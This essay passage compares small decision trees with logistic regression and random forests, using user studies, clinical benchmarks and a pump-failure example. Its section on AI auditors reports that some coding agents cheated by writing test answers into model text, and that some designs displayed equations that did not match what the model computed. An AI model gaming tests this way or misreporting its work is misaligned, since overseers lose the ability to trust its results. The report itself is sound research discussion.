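Souza and colleagues did not test whether people read their trees more easily. They measured accuracy, which can be high even when a tree performs poorly on rare events. Their program shortens the explanation of each decision without limiting the number of features in the whole tree, so the plant might have to maintain just as many sensors.

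### The apartment price experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the most thorough test of how people use models with few features. It reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. One group saw only these facts, while the other four also saw the predictions of a linear regression model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight. Half of the people shown a model could see its coefficients (\$350,000 per bathroom and \$1,000 per square foot, plus six more in the larger model).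 The other half saw a black box that displayed only the predicted price. The two models were almost equally accurate, and their predictions for the ordinary test apartments were identical after rounding to the nearest \$100,000, so any difference between these four groups came from how the model was presented.

After ten practice apartments, each participant went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. As the researchers expected, people were best at guessing the predictions of the transparent two-feature model. The researchers also expected people to follow this model more closely than the eight-feature black box, but they found no significant difference in how far people's estimates were from the model's predictions. Following the two-feature model more closely would have helped on ordinary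 apartments, where it was more accurate than the people using it.

The researchers invented the last apartment, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, to test whether people would correct a large error. The three bathrooms alone added \$1.05 million to the predicted price, which was far too high. All the groups with a model gave higher estimates than the group without one, and people who saw an open model stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who saw a black box. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with an open model also made larger errors than people with a black box.

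The other three experiments checked possible explanations for these results.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Were people with an open model worse at correcting the large error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before they saw the model | No significant difference |
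| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

The third experiment also measured how far people moved toward the model's prediction. The measure, called the weight of advice, is $|u_2 - u_1| / |m - u_1|$, where $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $u_2$ is the final one and $m$ is the prediction. Someone who starts at \$800,000, sees a prediction of \$1.2 million and settles on \$1 million has a weight of 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the open two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. Another group saw the black box's predictions labeled "Human Expert", and the label made no significant difference either.

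Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. People who had correctly guessed the model's high prediction might also have stuck too closely to that figure. In the fourth experiment, the researchers therefore left out the guessing step and used only the two-feature models. Some participants also saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people with an open model were again worse at correcting the error, so the guessing step could not fully explain the problem. With the message, both groups corrected more of the error and the gap between them was no longer significant, which supports the idea that the coefficients distracted people.

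The number of features had less effect on error correction than whether the model was open. But in a later analysis of the first two experiments, people were least able to guess the predictions of the open model with eight features. On ordinary apartments, they also followed this model least closely and made the largest errors with it. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

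### What applies to auditors and trees

The participants were laypeople working with linear models, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that results might differ for experts or decision trees. A trained auditor knows to look for strange inputs and might be harder to distract. Following a path in a small tree also requires no arithmetic. But the open model in the fourth experiment had only two features and still made people worse at correcting errors, so a four-leaf tree on a control room screen might have the same effect.

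The task also differed from an audit. Participants judged one apartment at a time with the model's prediction in front of them, much as an operator judges one pump during a shift. An auditor studies the rule in advance and looks for cases it will get wrong. An open model helped with this even in these experiments. The researchers chose their unusual apartments by looking at the coefficients and seeing that the model would overprice extra bathrooms.

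The plant could therefore give the auditor the whole tree and design the operator's screen differently. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own judgment before showing the prediction, and hiding the model's details until they ask for them. For example, the screen could flag a running pump whose vibration sensor reads zero.

### Experiments with trees

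Slack and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work out by hand what a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network would predict, and analyzed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried. These participants answered correctly 77% of the time for the tree, 64% for the logistic regression and 60% for the neural network, when guessing would give 50%. When asked what each model would predict after a small change to one input, they were right 77%, 62% and 54% of the time, respectively. Part of the tree's advantage is that it needs only comparisons, while the other models required multiplication and a calculator. Participants' accuracy on the tree fell as the number of steps on its path increased.

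In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted the decisions of a software agent. They answered more questions correctly when given a tree than when given a description in words.

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) gave a 98-question survey to data-mining experts, other IT specialists and students. Of the 69 respondents, 52 completed every task. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as birds and mammals. The depth of the leaf that a person had to reach had the strongest influence on speed and perceived difficulty. When people had to classify an animal, a deeper leaf significantly increased the answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons. When they rated how hard a whole tree was to understand, their ratings had a correlation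 of 0.97 with the number of leaves, compared with 0.57 for the tree's depth. The length of the path therefore matters most for checking one decision, and the number of leaves for reviewing the whole model.

In one task, which was similar to an audit, respondents had to find what was unusual about some animals in a class, such as birds that cannot fly, from how the tree separated them from the rest. They answered correctly 72.8% of the time, compared with 97.6% when classifying an animal. On the harder task, the experts, who had doctorates in data mining, scored 89%, and the students scored 64%. An auditor who reads every leaf of the pump tree will probably notice a rule that treats hot pumps as safer, but even an expert could miss it.

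Piltaver and colleagues did not vary the number of different features, so their survey cannot show whether four splits on one feature are easier to follow than splits on four features. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) provide some indirect evidence in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They had people apply sets of rules about the food and medicine that imaginary aliens needed, and analyzed the answers of 367 participants who had passed a practice test. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra line of rules added about one second. Repeating the same condition in more rules had no significant effect. This suggests that a second split on vibration would be easier to follow than a split on a new feature. However, each concept in these experiments combined several conditions, which is harder to understand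 than a single sensor reading.

Not everyone likes reading trees. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of how laypeople react to different kinds of explanation, one participant called the tree "the most logical one", but another said it would be hard to explain to family. Some participants had reservations even about a tree with two features and two layers. One participant suggested highlighting the path that the user's own case takes through the tree, which would also help an operator check a single alarm.

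### The work behind each feature

Someone also has to define each feature precisely, which is separate work from reading the model. "Vibration" could mean an average over a minute or the highest reading in a day, and it could be measured at either end of the pump. A threshold of 7.1 millimeters per second means something different in each case. In the survey by Piltaver and colleagues, people on average found a tree with meaningful names easier to understand than the same tree with meaningless ones.

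A familiar feature name can also be misleading. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged whether words pointed to positive or negative sentiment. A model had used these words in unexpected ways to classify texts. Without further help, people were right only half the time, no better than guessing. They did significantly better when they could see how often each word appeared in positive and negative texts. An auditor of the pump tree could similarly look at failure rates at different temperatures.

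Every input can also fail. Suppose each one independently has a 2% chance of being missing or wrong in any given case. The chance that at least one of $n$ inputs has failed is

$$1 - 0.98^n,$$

which is 5.9% for three inputs and 45.5% for 30. For a single decision by a tree, only the features on the path matter. If a tree has 30 features but each path uses three, the chance that a failed input affects a particular decision is at most 5.9%. The technicians still have 30 sensors to repair, though, and in any given case an average of 0.6 of them will have failed.

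Real failures are often not independent. If all the sensors share a power supply and fail only when it does, the chance of a failure is 2% whether the model uses three inputs or 30. A failed input does not always change the decision. A vibration sensor stuck at zero prevents the pump tree from ever raising an alarm, but a model that combines 30 readings might hardly change its prediction. Extra inputs can also make a model more reliable. If the plant fits three vibration sensors to each pump and uses the middle reading, two of them have to fail before the reading can be wrong. If they fail independently, the chance of this is 0.12%, compared with 2% for a single sensor.

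Sensors also drift, meaning their readings gradually shift even though the pump has not changed. If the plant tests every sensor for drift once a month, and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, three sensors will produce a false alarm about once every seven months. Thirty sensors will produce 1.5 a month, and someone has to investigate each one.

The plant must also protect the tree's inputs from manipulation. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) describes an experiment on how people respond when they know how a model scores them. Participants saw the true weights given to parts of a job application and had ten hours to divide among them. With two features of unequal weight, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter. A published tree shows even more precisely how to change the result. A contractor who is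 paid a bonus for having few alarms could stop the pump tree from raising one by making the pressure gauge read 1.9 bar instead of 1.8. With fewer features, the plant has fewer gauges to protect, but tampering with any one of them is likely to have a larger effect.

An irrelevant feature, however, can help a reader spot bad advice. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which a digital assistant gives directions and highlights a path in its decision tree. Participants should ignore the advice if that path includes rush-hour traffic, which is irrelevant to the right choice in the experiment. A small tree makes this check easy, provided the reader knows which features are relevant.

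### When a dropped feature is the only sign of a failure

A tree that leaves out a feature can miss failures that show up in no other reading. Suppose that 30 of the 40 failures in the pump tree's safest leaf come from worn seals, and the only warning is a low level of seal fluid. The level is low in 100 of the 80,000 cases in that leaf, including these 30. Splitting the leaf on fluid level would put those 100 cases in a leaf of their own with a 30% risk of failure, slightly higher than the risk in the tree's alarm leaf.

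The fluid-level split would lower the tree's total Gini impurity by only 0.00018, compared with 0.0010 for the pressure split and 0.00059 for the vibration split. If the plant allowed only two features, CART would therefore probably keep vibration and pressure and leave out fluid level. That would be a poor choice for the maintenance crew, because adding the fluid leaf to the alarm would raise the number of failures caught from 280 to 310, or from 56% to 62%, and would require only 100 more inspections. To find 30 more failures by inspecting random pumps from the leaf with a 3% risk, the crew would need about 1,000 inspections.

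Before dropping a feature, the plant should therefore look at which failures the smaller model misses, as well as how many. If most of the newly missed failures have the same cause, the dropped feature was probably the only sign of it. The plant could also keep the two-feature tree and add a separate alarm for low seal fluid. The alarm is easy to check, but the plant would again need to have the sensor and maintain it.

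### When the auditor is an AI

An AI auditor could read models that are too long for a person, so the number of splits might matter less. Two studies from 2026 tested how well language models read other models.

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, gave a language model the printed text of a fitted model and asked it questions, such as what the model would predict for certain inputs or which feature mattered most. On 157 questions, GPT-4o was correct 69% of the time for an ordinary linear regression, 66% for a tree with up to eight leaves, and 17% for TabPFN, a neural network that predicted better than either. The linear model was about as easy for GPT-4o to read as the small tree, whereas the people in the study by Slack and colleagues did much better with trees than with logistic regression. The two studies used different questions, so this comparison is rough.

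Singh and colleagues then had coding agents design new models that would both predict well and be easy for a language model to read. Many of the best designs strictly limited the length of the printed text, for example by fixing the tree depth or capping the number of features. Short models therefore seem to help AI readers too. But some of the agents cheated by writing the test answers into the model's text. Some of the successful designs also print a simplified equation while a more exact model makes the predictions. The equation an auditor reads may therefore not match what the model computes, which is the problem Rudin raised about explanations of black boxes.

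In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small neural networks to decide which radiotherapy requests a specialist should review, based on eight inputs and a written protocol with four rules. They planted a flaw in 18 of the main networks, then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to audit each network from its protocol and raw weights, without running any code. It named the broken rule in 16 of the 18. These were all 15 networks that ignored a rule or used a shifted threshold, and only one of the three with a hidden trigger, a narrow set of conditions under which the network makes a wrong decision.

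Confirming that a network was sound was harder. Of five healthy networks, Claude cleared only two without being forced to give an answer, and one of these took 38 minutes. It raised a false alarm about another, and its proposed repair would have made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. These networks had only eight inputs, and most had 433 parameters. Using few features therefore does not make a model easy to audit if the model combines them in complicated ways.

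A tree with the same eight inputs would be easier to check for hidden triggers. The trigger in these networks affected requests with a missing body structure and a target volume between 212 and 216 cubic centimeters. A tree with the same trigger would need splits near 212 and 216, which a human or AI auditor could see in the printed rules.

Nusrat and Nusrat also found a faster way to detect the flaws. They ran all 21 main networks on about 400,000 test requests and compared the results with the protocol. This took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from every healthy one. The plant could not test its whole pump model this way, because no protocol specifies which pumps will fail, but it could test narrower requirements, such as a rule that the alarm must sound above a certain vibration level.

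Even if an AI auditor could read a model with 30 features as easily as one with three, the larger model would still have a 45.5% chance of at least one failed input in any given case. The plant would also have to define all 30 features, maintain the sensors and protect the sensors from tampering.

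## How much accuracy does a small tree lose on ordinary data?

A single tree is easier to audit than competing models, but it usually predicts less well. In clinical studies where the event is not especially rare, its ROC-AUC is often 0.05 to 0.12 lower than that of logistic regression on the same data. Random forests do about as well as logistic regression in most of these studies, and better on many other kinds of data. The gaps vary widely with how the features relate to the outcome, and on some data a single tree predicts just as well.

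### Why a single tree loses accuracy

Suppose a pump's risk of failure rises in a straight line from 0% to 8% between the lowest and the highest vibration reading. A tree that divides this range into four equal leaves predicts 1%, 3%, 5% and 7%. Each prediction is exact at the middle of its leaf and off by one percentage point at the edges. Eight equal leaves would halve that error. A linear model would fit this risk exactly with two numbers, a starting level and a slope.

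Effects that add up are even harder for a small tree to represent. If temperature and pressure change the risk in the same gradual way, a tree with four steps for each of the three readings needs 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 leaves, or a depth of six. If ten warning signs each add their own amount to the risk, a tree needs a leaf for each of the 1,024 combinations to get all the risks right. A formula that adds up the effects needs eleven numbers, one for each sign and a constant. A tree of depth three can check at most three of the ten signs for any one pump, so it misses what the other seven contribute.

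A tree also makes poor use of its data, because it estimates the risk in each leaf from the cases in that leaf alone. If heat adds two percentage points to every pump's risk, the tree has to learn this again in every branch. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, worked out what this costs when a tree predicts a continuous quantity. For a tree with $L$ leaves and $n$ training cases, the expected squared error is at least

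$$\sum_{\text{leaves } \ell} P(\ell)\,\mathrm{Var}(f \mid \ell) + \frac{L v}{2n},$$

where $f$ is the true average outcome for a case with given features, $P(\ell)$ is the share of cases in leaf $\ell$, and $v$ is the variance of the noise. The sum on the left is the error from giving all the cases in a leaf the same prediction, and it shrinks as the tree gains leaves. The term on the right is the error from estimating each leaf's average with limited data, and it grows in proportion to the number of leaves.

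Tan and colleagues then considered outcomes that are the sum of smooth effects of $k$ features. Even the best possible tree's error shrinks no faster than $n^{-2/(k+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of cases. With ten features this is $n^{-1/6}$, so halving the error takes 64 times as many cases. For methods designed for such sums, the error can shrink in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$, so halving it takes 2.8 times as many. The proof covers trees that choose their splits on one sample and estimate the leaf averages on another, whereas CART uses one sample for both. But the proof allows for the best possible splits, so replacing greedy search with a better search cannot remove this part of the loss.

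Finally, a tree depends heavily on its training sample. In the pump tree's high-vibration node, the pressure split is only slightly better than a second vibration split. With a tenth of the data, this node would hold only about 40 failures, and chance could easily make the vibration split look better. CART would then choose that split, and every rule below it could change. Trees trained on two equally good sets of records can therefore give quite different predictions for the same pump.

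### What averaging many trees achieves

A random forest mainly reduces this dependence on the sample. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one tree's prediction for a given pump across different training samples, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the predictions of any two trees in the forest. The variance of the average of $B$ trees contains $B$ variances and $B(B-1)$ covariances, each divided by $B^2$:

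$$\frac{B\sigma^2 + B(B-1)\rho\sigma^2}{B^2} = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{B}.$$

Suppose one tree's predictions have a standard deviation of four percentage points, so $\sigma^2 = 16$. With a correlation of 0.3 between trees, a forest of 100 trees has a variance of 0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 16/100 = 4.9, or a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, for other values.

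| Correlation between trees | 1 tree | 10 trees | 100 trees | Unlimited trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Adding trees beyond the first hundred barely improves a random forest's accuracy. Making the trees less alike helps much more, which is why Breiman let each split choose from only a small random group of features. Averaging also makes the predictions change less abruptly, because each tree puts its thresholds in slightly different places.

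Averaging trees cannot correct an error they all share. If every tree has a depth of two, neither the trees nor their average can represent a risk that depends on three readings in combination. Forests therefore use deep trees, which are individually unstable but share few such errors. A single small tree is more stable than a single deep one, but its predictions change in coarse steps and it leaves out many effects.

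### When effects add up and when they interact

Logistic regression does well when each feature has roughly the same effect whatever the values of the other features. The effects have to add up in the weighted sum $z$, so they multiply the odds of failure (the number of failures for each non-failure). Suppose the odds are 1 to 99 for a cool pump with low vibration. If high vibration multiplies the odds by five and high temperature multiplies them by three, a hot pump with high vibration has odds of 15 to 99.

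| | Normal temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Low vibration | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| High vibration | 4.8% | 13.2% |

Logistic regression reproduces all four risks with three numbers, $z = -4.60 + 1.61 \times \text{vibration} + 1.10 \times \text{temperature}$, where each reading is 1 if high and 0 if not. A tree needs four leaves here, and that number doubles with each additional sign of this kind.

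In percentages, the same effects do not seem additive, since heat adds 1.9 points at low vibration and 8.4 at high vibration. Whether two features interact therefore depends partly on the scale. The essay *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator* illustrates this with gemstones that cost \$100 if small and red, \$200 if small and blue, \$300 if big and red, and \$600 if big and blue. A model that adds a dollar amount for each feature needs an extra \$200 for stones that are both big and blue, while a model that doubles the price for blue and triples it for big fits all four prices without an extra term.

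Some interactions remain on any scale. Suppose a pump has an inlet valve and an outlet valve. Its risk is 10% when exactly one valve is open and 1% when both are open or both are closed, and all four combinations are equally common. The average risk is then 5.5% whether the inlet valve is open or closed, and the same is true of the outlet valve. Logistic regression therefore gives neither valve any weight, predicts 5.5% for every pump, and has a ROC-AUC of 0.5. A tree of depth two can separate the dangerous combinations from the safe ones and reach 0.72. CART might still miss this tree, because a first split on either valve does not improve predictions by itself.

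Interactions rarely cancel out so completely. In the pump data, even a plain logistic regression would pick up part of the effect of low pressure.

### A 2019 review of clinical models

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 medical studies, published between January 2016 and August 2017, that used both logistic regression and other methods to predict a yes-or-no outcome. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate features, and the median event rate was 18%. Fifty-eight of the studies provided 282 comparisons between logistic regression and a machine-learning method, such as a single tree, a random forest or a neural network.

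A comparison counted as having a low risk of bias only if it passed five checks. Both methods had to start from the same features, select features in the same way, prepare continuous measurements in the same way, correct for uneven outcomes in the same way, and be tested soundly. About half of the comparisons passed. The table shows the difference in logit(AUC), which is $\ln(\text{AUC}/(1-\text{AUC}))$, between each method and logistic regression. Negative figures mean that logistic regression did better, and the number of comparisons is in parentheses.

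| Method | Low risk of bias | High risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Single trees | −0.34 (16) | 0.05 (26) |
| Random forests | 0.06 (39) | 0.41 (20) |
| Support vector machines | 0.03 (17) | 0.33 (26) |
| Neural networks | −0.12 (27) | 0.71 (25) |
| Other methods | −0.09 (46) | 0.31 (40) |
| All machine learning | 0.00 (145) | 0.34 (137) |

In the sounder comparisons, machine learning as a whole had no advantage over logistic regression, and single trees did clearly worse, with an AUC 0.34 lower on the logit scale. If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.80, its logit is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. Subtracting 0.34 gives 1.05, which converts back to an AUC of $1/(1+e^{-1.05})$, or 0.74, for the tree. The 95% confidence interval for the tree's AUC runs from 0.68 to 0.79, so the loss could be small or severe. A forest's advantage of 0.06 on the logit scale would raise the AUC only from 0.80 to 0.81.

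Poor testing, the most common fault, probably explains a large part of machine learning's apparent advantage in the other 137 comparisons. Testing on training cases inflates the scores of flexible models the most. For example, in *Development and internal validation of a prediction model for hypoxic hepatitis* (2026), a random forest using three features from 626 heart surgery patients had a perfect AUC of 1.000 on its training data but 0.911 in cross-validation. Logistic regression fell only from 0.907 to 0.904.

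The review provides less evidence about small trees than about single trees in general, because it groups trees of all sizes together. Many of the trees may also have been poorly tuned. Of the 30 studies that used them, only four clearly described how they tuned settings such as tree size, and five used the software's defaults. But most of the logistic regressions were basic too, as only seven studies looked for nonlinear effects and only eight mentioned interactions.

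### Clinical studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent clinical studies mostly fit the same pattern. *Association and discriminative value of insulin resistance surrogate markers for aortic stiffness* (2026) compared six models for identifying adults with stiff arteries, and the single tree came last. *Predictors of mild cognitive impairment in older adults living with HIV* (2026) also found that logistic regression significantly outperformed a tree. *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making* (Siwingwa, Mutale and colleagues, 2026) predicted which HIV patients in Zambia would develop a cluster of metabolic problems. The exception is *Machine Learning-Driven Personalized Risk Prediction* (2026), on muscle loss (sarcopenia) in older Europeans with arthritis, where a tree beat logistic regression. The table lists the ROC-AUC of each model. XGBoost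 is a program for boosted trees, which are small trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

| Outcome | Single tree | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial stiffness | 0.810 | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.938 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 0.916 | 0.961 | – | – |
| Metabolic syndrome | 0.534 | 0.633 | 0.616 | 0.596 |
| Sarcopenia | 0.921 | 0.882 | – | 0.933 |

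The loss for arterial stiffness would matter in practice. At nearly the same specificity (87.0% for the tree and 86.3% for logistic regression), the tree found 75.3% of the affected people, compared with 86.7% for logistic regression. The result for metabolic syndrome is much less certain because only 54 patients in the test set developed it, and the confidence intervals for the tree (0.451 to 0.618) and logistic regression (0.548 to 0.718) overlap. In the sarcopenia study, the tree was close behind XGBoost, which the researchers rejected partly because its probabilities were poorly calibrated. These four examples are not a systematic sample, and a single tree in such a study may be too large to read in full.

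Ensembles still show little advantage over logistic regression in medicine. In *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men*, Afrifa-Yamoah, Peprah-Yamoah and colleagues (2026) followed 13,519 men, of whom 9.7% developed high blood pressure within ten years. Logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees all had a ROC-AUC of about 0.77, and a model with only six features did almost as well. In *Predicting mental health risk in adolescents using interpretable machine learning* (2026), the ROC-AUC was 0.805 for logistic regression, 0.806 for XGBoost and 0.793 for a forest. *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival* (2026), a review of models for kidney transplants, found differences in both directions, centered near zero, but almost every report had a high risk of bias.

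Small studies cannot establish that two models are equally good. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* (2026) found AUCs of 0.881 for logistic regression, 0.885 for XGBoost and 0.870 for a forest. With 78 patients, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.031, about twice the largest difference it observed. The paper therefore warns against treating its result as evidence that the models are equivalent.

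Larger collections of data support the same conclusion. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 28 studies of patients who had survived a heart attack. Logistic regression scored 0.80 on validation data. Random forests scored 0.87 on training data but dropped by 0.10 on validation data, more than any other method.

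*Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Clinical data sets tend to be small and noisy, with a few well-chosen features whose effects are close to linear. Flexible methods have little extra structure to find, and they need more cases to find it. *Predicting 6-month decisional regret among family surrogate decision-makers of ICU patients* (2026) is a clear example. Its training set had about 235 people, and its features were five questionnaire scores. The risk seemed to rise or fall steadily with each score. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.999 in training and 0.722 on the test set, where logistic regression did best.

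*Contraceptive ever-use among women of reproductive age in Northern Ghana* (2026) reports a larger gap on other health data, with a random forest scoring 0.865 and logistic regression 0.727. Strong interactions between variables could explain the gap, but so could scoring the forest on the same women whose data trained it.

### Benchmarks on many kinds of data

Forests do better against logistic regression when the comparison goes beyond medicine. *Random forest versus logistic regression* (Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix, 2018) compared the two methods on 243 data sets, with the forest at its default settings. The forest was more accurate on about 69% of them, and its AUC was 0.041 higher on average. *Don't dismiss logistic regression* (2020) reported a larger gap on 556 data sets, with an average AUC of 0.87 for forests and 0.81 for plain logistic regression.

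In the same study, the gap was wider, at about 0.08, on the 277 small data sets (at most 2,500 cases and 110 features). Small size alone therefore cannot explain why logistic regression performs so well in medicine. The noise in clinical data and the simple form of many clinical effects probably matter more.

A more recent benchmark includes trees that are nearly small enough to read. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and limited the trees to a depth of six. In 79 of the data sets, the task was to predict a yes-or-no outcome. They scored these by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity:

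$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}.$$

For the pump tree with the alarm only in its riskiest leaf, this is 2 × 0.28 × 0.56/0.84, or 0.37.

On the yes-or-no tasks, the trees and logistic regression had largely overlapping scores, and statistical tests showed no clear order among them. The only methods that stood apart were naive Bayes, which did worst, and explainable boosting machines, which did slightly better than the rest. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, while explainable boosting machines learn a separate curve for each feature and add up the results, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. Scoring the predicted probabilities instead of the yes-or-no predictions did not produce a clear order either.

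Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which method would perform best from properties of the data, such as its size, its noise and the balance of the outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, this mostly failed. The one pattern they found was that logistic regression ranked higher and trees lower when a single feature separated the two classes well. This is surprising because a tree needs only one split to use such a feature.

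The result was clearer on the other 137 data sets, where the task was to predict a quantity. Explainable boosting machines came first, and trees were in the lowest group with linear models. Trees did poorly when the true relationship was close to linear, and linear models did poorly when it was not, which fits the argument about steps and sums. A tree's coarse steps may do less harm in yes-or-no predictions, which depend only on which side of a cutoff a case falls.

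This benchmark is the best evidence that a depth-limited tree can often be about as accurate as logistic regression outside medicine. It included no random forests, so it does not show that such a tree can match them. Forests were more accurate than logistic regression on average in the older benchmarks, which suggests that they would usually be more accurate than small trees too. Trees with a depth below six might also have done worse.

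### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

Rudin claims that readable models need not be less accurate, and the evidence supports this much better for readable models as a group than for small trees. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) quotes Breiman's grades for random forests, A+ for prediction and F for interpretability, which fit the opposing view that one must choose between the two.

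On most clinical data, logistic regression is readable and as accurate as the ensembles. On more varied data it often falls behind, but models that add up curves may close much of the gap. Billa and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that focused on such models and found strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. An auditor can inspect each curve separately, but working out a prediction by hand takes more effort than following a path in a small tree.

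Small trees usually lose accuracy when many features each contribute a little, as they often do in medicine. They are most likely to match other models when a few features provide most of the predictive information and the effects of those features have sharp thresholds or depend on one another. For example, a tree of depth two suits a pump that fails only when high vibration and low pressure occur together, but it is too coarse for a pump whose risk rises gradually with age, heat, load and vibration.

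The plant can find out which description fits its pumps by training a small tree, a logistic regression and a forest on the same records and testing them on newer ones. If the regression matches the forest and both beat the tree, the effects are probably close to additive, and the regression is the better of the two readable models. If the tree matches the forest and both beat the regression, thresholds or interactions probably matter, and the small tree loses no accuracy. If the forest beats both, the plant should try adding curves and likely interactions to the regression before concluding that a readable model must be less accurate.

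## What changes when the event to be caught is rare?

Only 500 of the plant's 100,000 cases end in a failure, so a model that never sounds the alarm is 99.5% accurate. The pump tree, with its alarm in the riskiest leaf, catches 280 of those failures but is only 99.06% accurate, because it misses the other 220 and raises 720 false alarms. The same problem can occur with real data. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) recall in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* that a decision tree was about 97% accurate on a set of mammography records, while always predicting the more common outcome was 97.68% accurate.

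*A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) classifies events as extremely rare if they make up at most 1% of cases and very rare if they make up 1% to 5%. Pump failures, credit card fraud and paper breaks in paper mills are extremely rare by this definition. Civil wars, the subject of a long dispute about random forests and logistic regression, are very rare.

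### Why most alarms are false

An alarm multiplies the odds of failure by the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate:

$$\text{odds after an alarm} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{specificity}}.$$

If the plant sounds the alarm for all high-vibration pumps, the sensitivity is 80% and the false alarm rate is 4.62%, so an alarm multiplies the odds of failure by 17.3. This raises the odds from 1:199 to 17.3:199, a risk of 8%. The table applies the same alarm to plants with other failure rates.

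| Share of cases that fail | Precision | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81% | 0.2 |
| 2% | 26% | 2.8 |
| 0.5% | 8% | 11.5 |
| 0.05% | 0.9% | 116 |

At a failure rate of 0.5%, an alarm would have to multiply the odds of failure by 199 for half of the alarms to be true. If sensitivity is 80%, the false alarm rate can be at most 0.4%. Few models of any kind are that good, so the plant usually has to decide how many false alarms to accept.

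### Setting the alarm by cost

Suppose an inspection costs \$1,000, a planned repair costs another \$10,000, and an unexpected failure costs \$60,000. For a pump with failure risk $p$, sounding the alarm costs $1{,}000 + 10{,}000p$ on average, and staying silent costs $60{,}000p$. The alarm is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{1{,}000}{60{,}000 - 10{,}000} = 2\%.$$

This is the rule $p > 1/(1+c)$ with $c = 49$, because a false alarm wastes \$1,000 and a missed failure costs \$49,000 more than a caught one. The threshold is 2%, so the alarm should cover both the 28% leaf and the 3% leaf.

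| Leaves that trigger the alarm | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | \$30 million |
| High vibration with low pressure | 99.06% | \$17 million |
| All high vibration | 95.3% | \$15 million |
| All high vibration, and low vibration with high temperature | 80.4% | \$27 million |
| All | 0.5% | \$105 million |

Maximizing accuracy means treating a missed failure and a false alarm as equally bad, so a leaf should raise an alarm only if its probability of failure reaches 50%. No leaf does, so the most accurate policy never raises an alarm, and it costs twice as much as the cheapest policy.

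The plant needs only a rough estimate of what an unexpected failure costs. With these prices for inspections and repairs, the same two leaves should trigger the alarm for any failure cost between about \$43,000 and \$260,000. Both leaves contain pumps with high vibration, so a tree with only the vibration split would raise the same alarms. The pressure split is still useful for deciding which pumps to inspect first.

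A cost threshold works only if the predicted risks are right. For example, if the true risk in the 3% leaf had fallen to 1.5%, inspecting those pumps would lose money.

### Events matter more than cases

A data set of 100,000 cases sounds large, but most of the information about failures comes from the 500 cases that have one. Suppose an analyst wants to know how much higher vibration is before a failure. If vibration has standard deviation $\sigma$ in both groups, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

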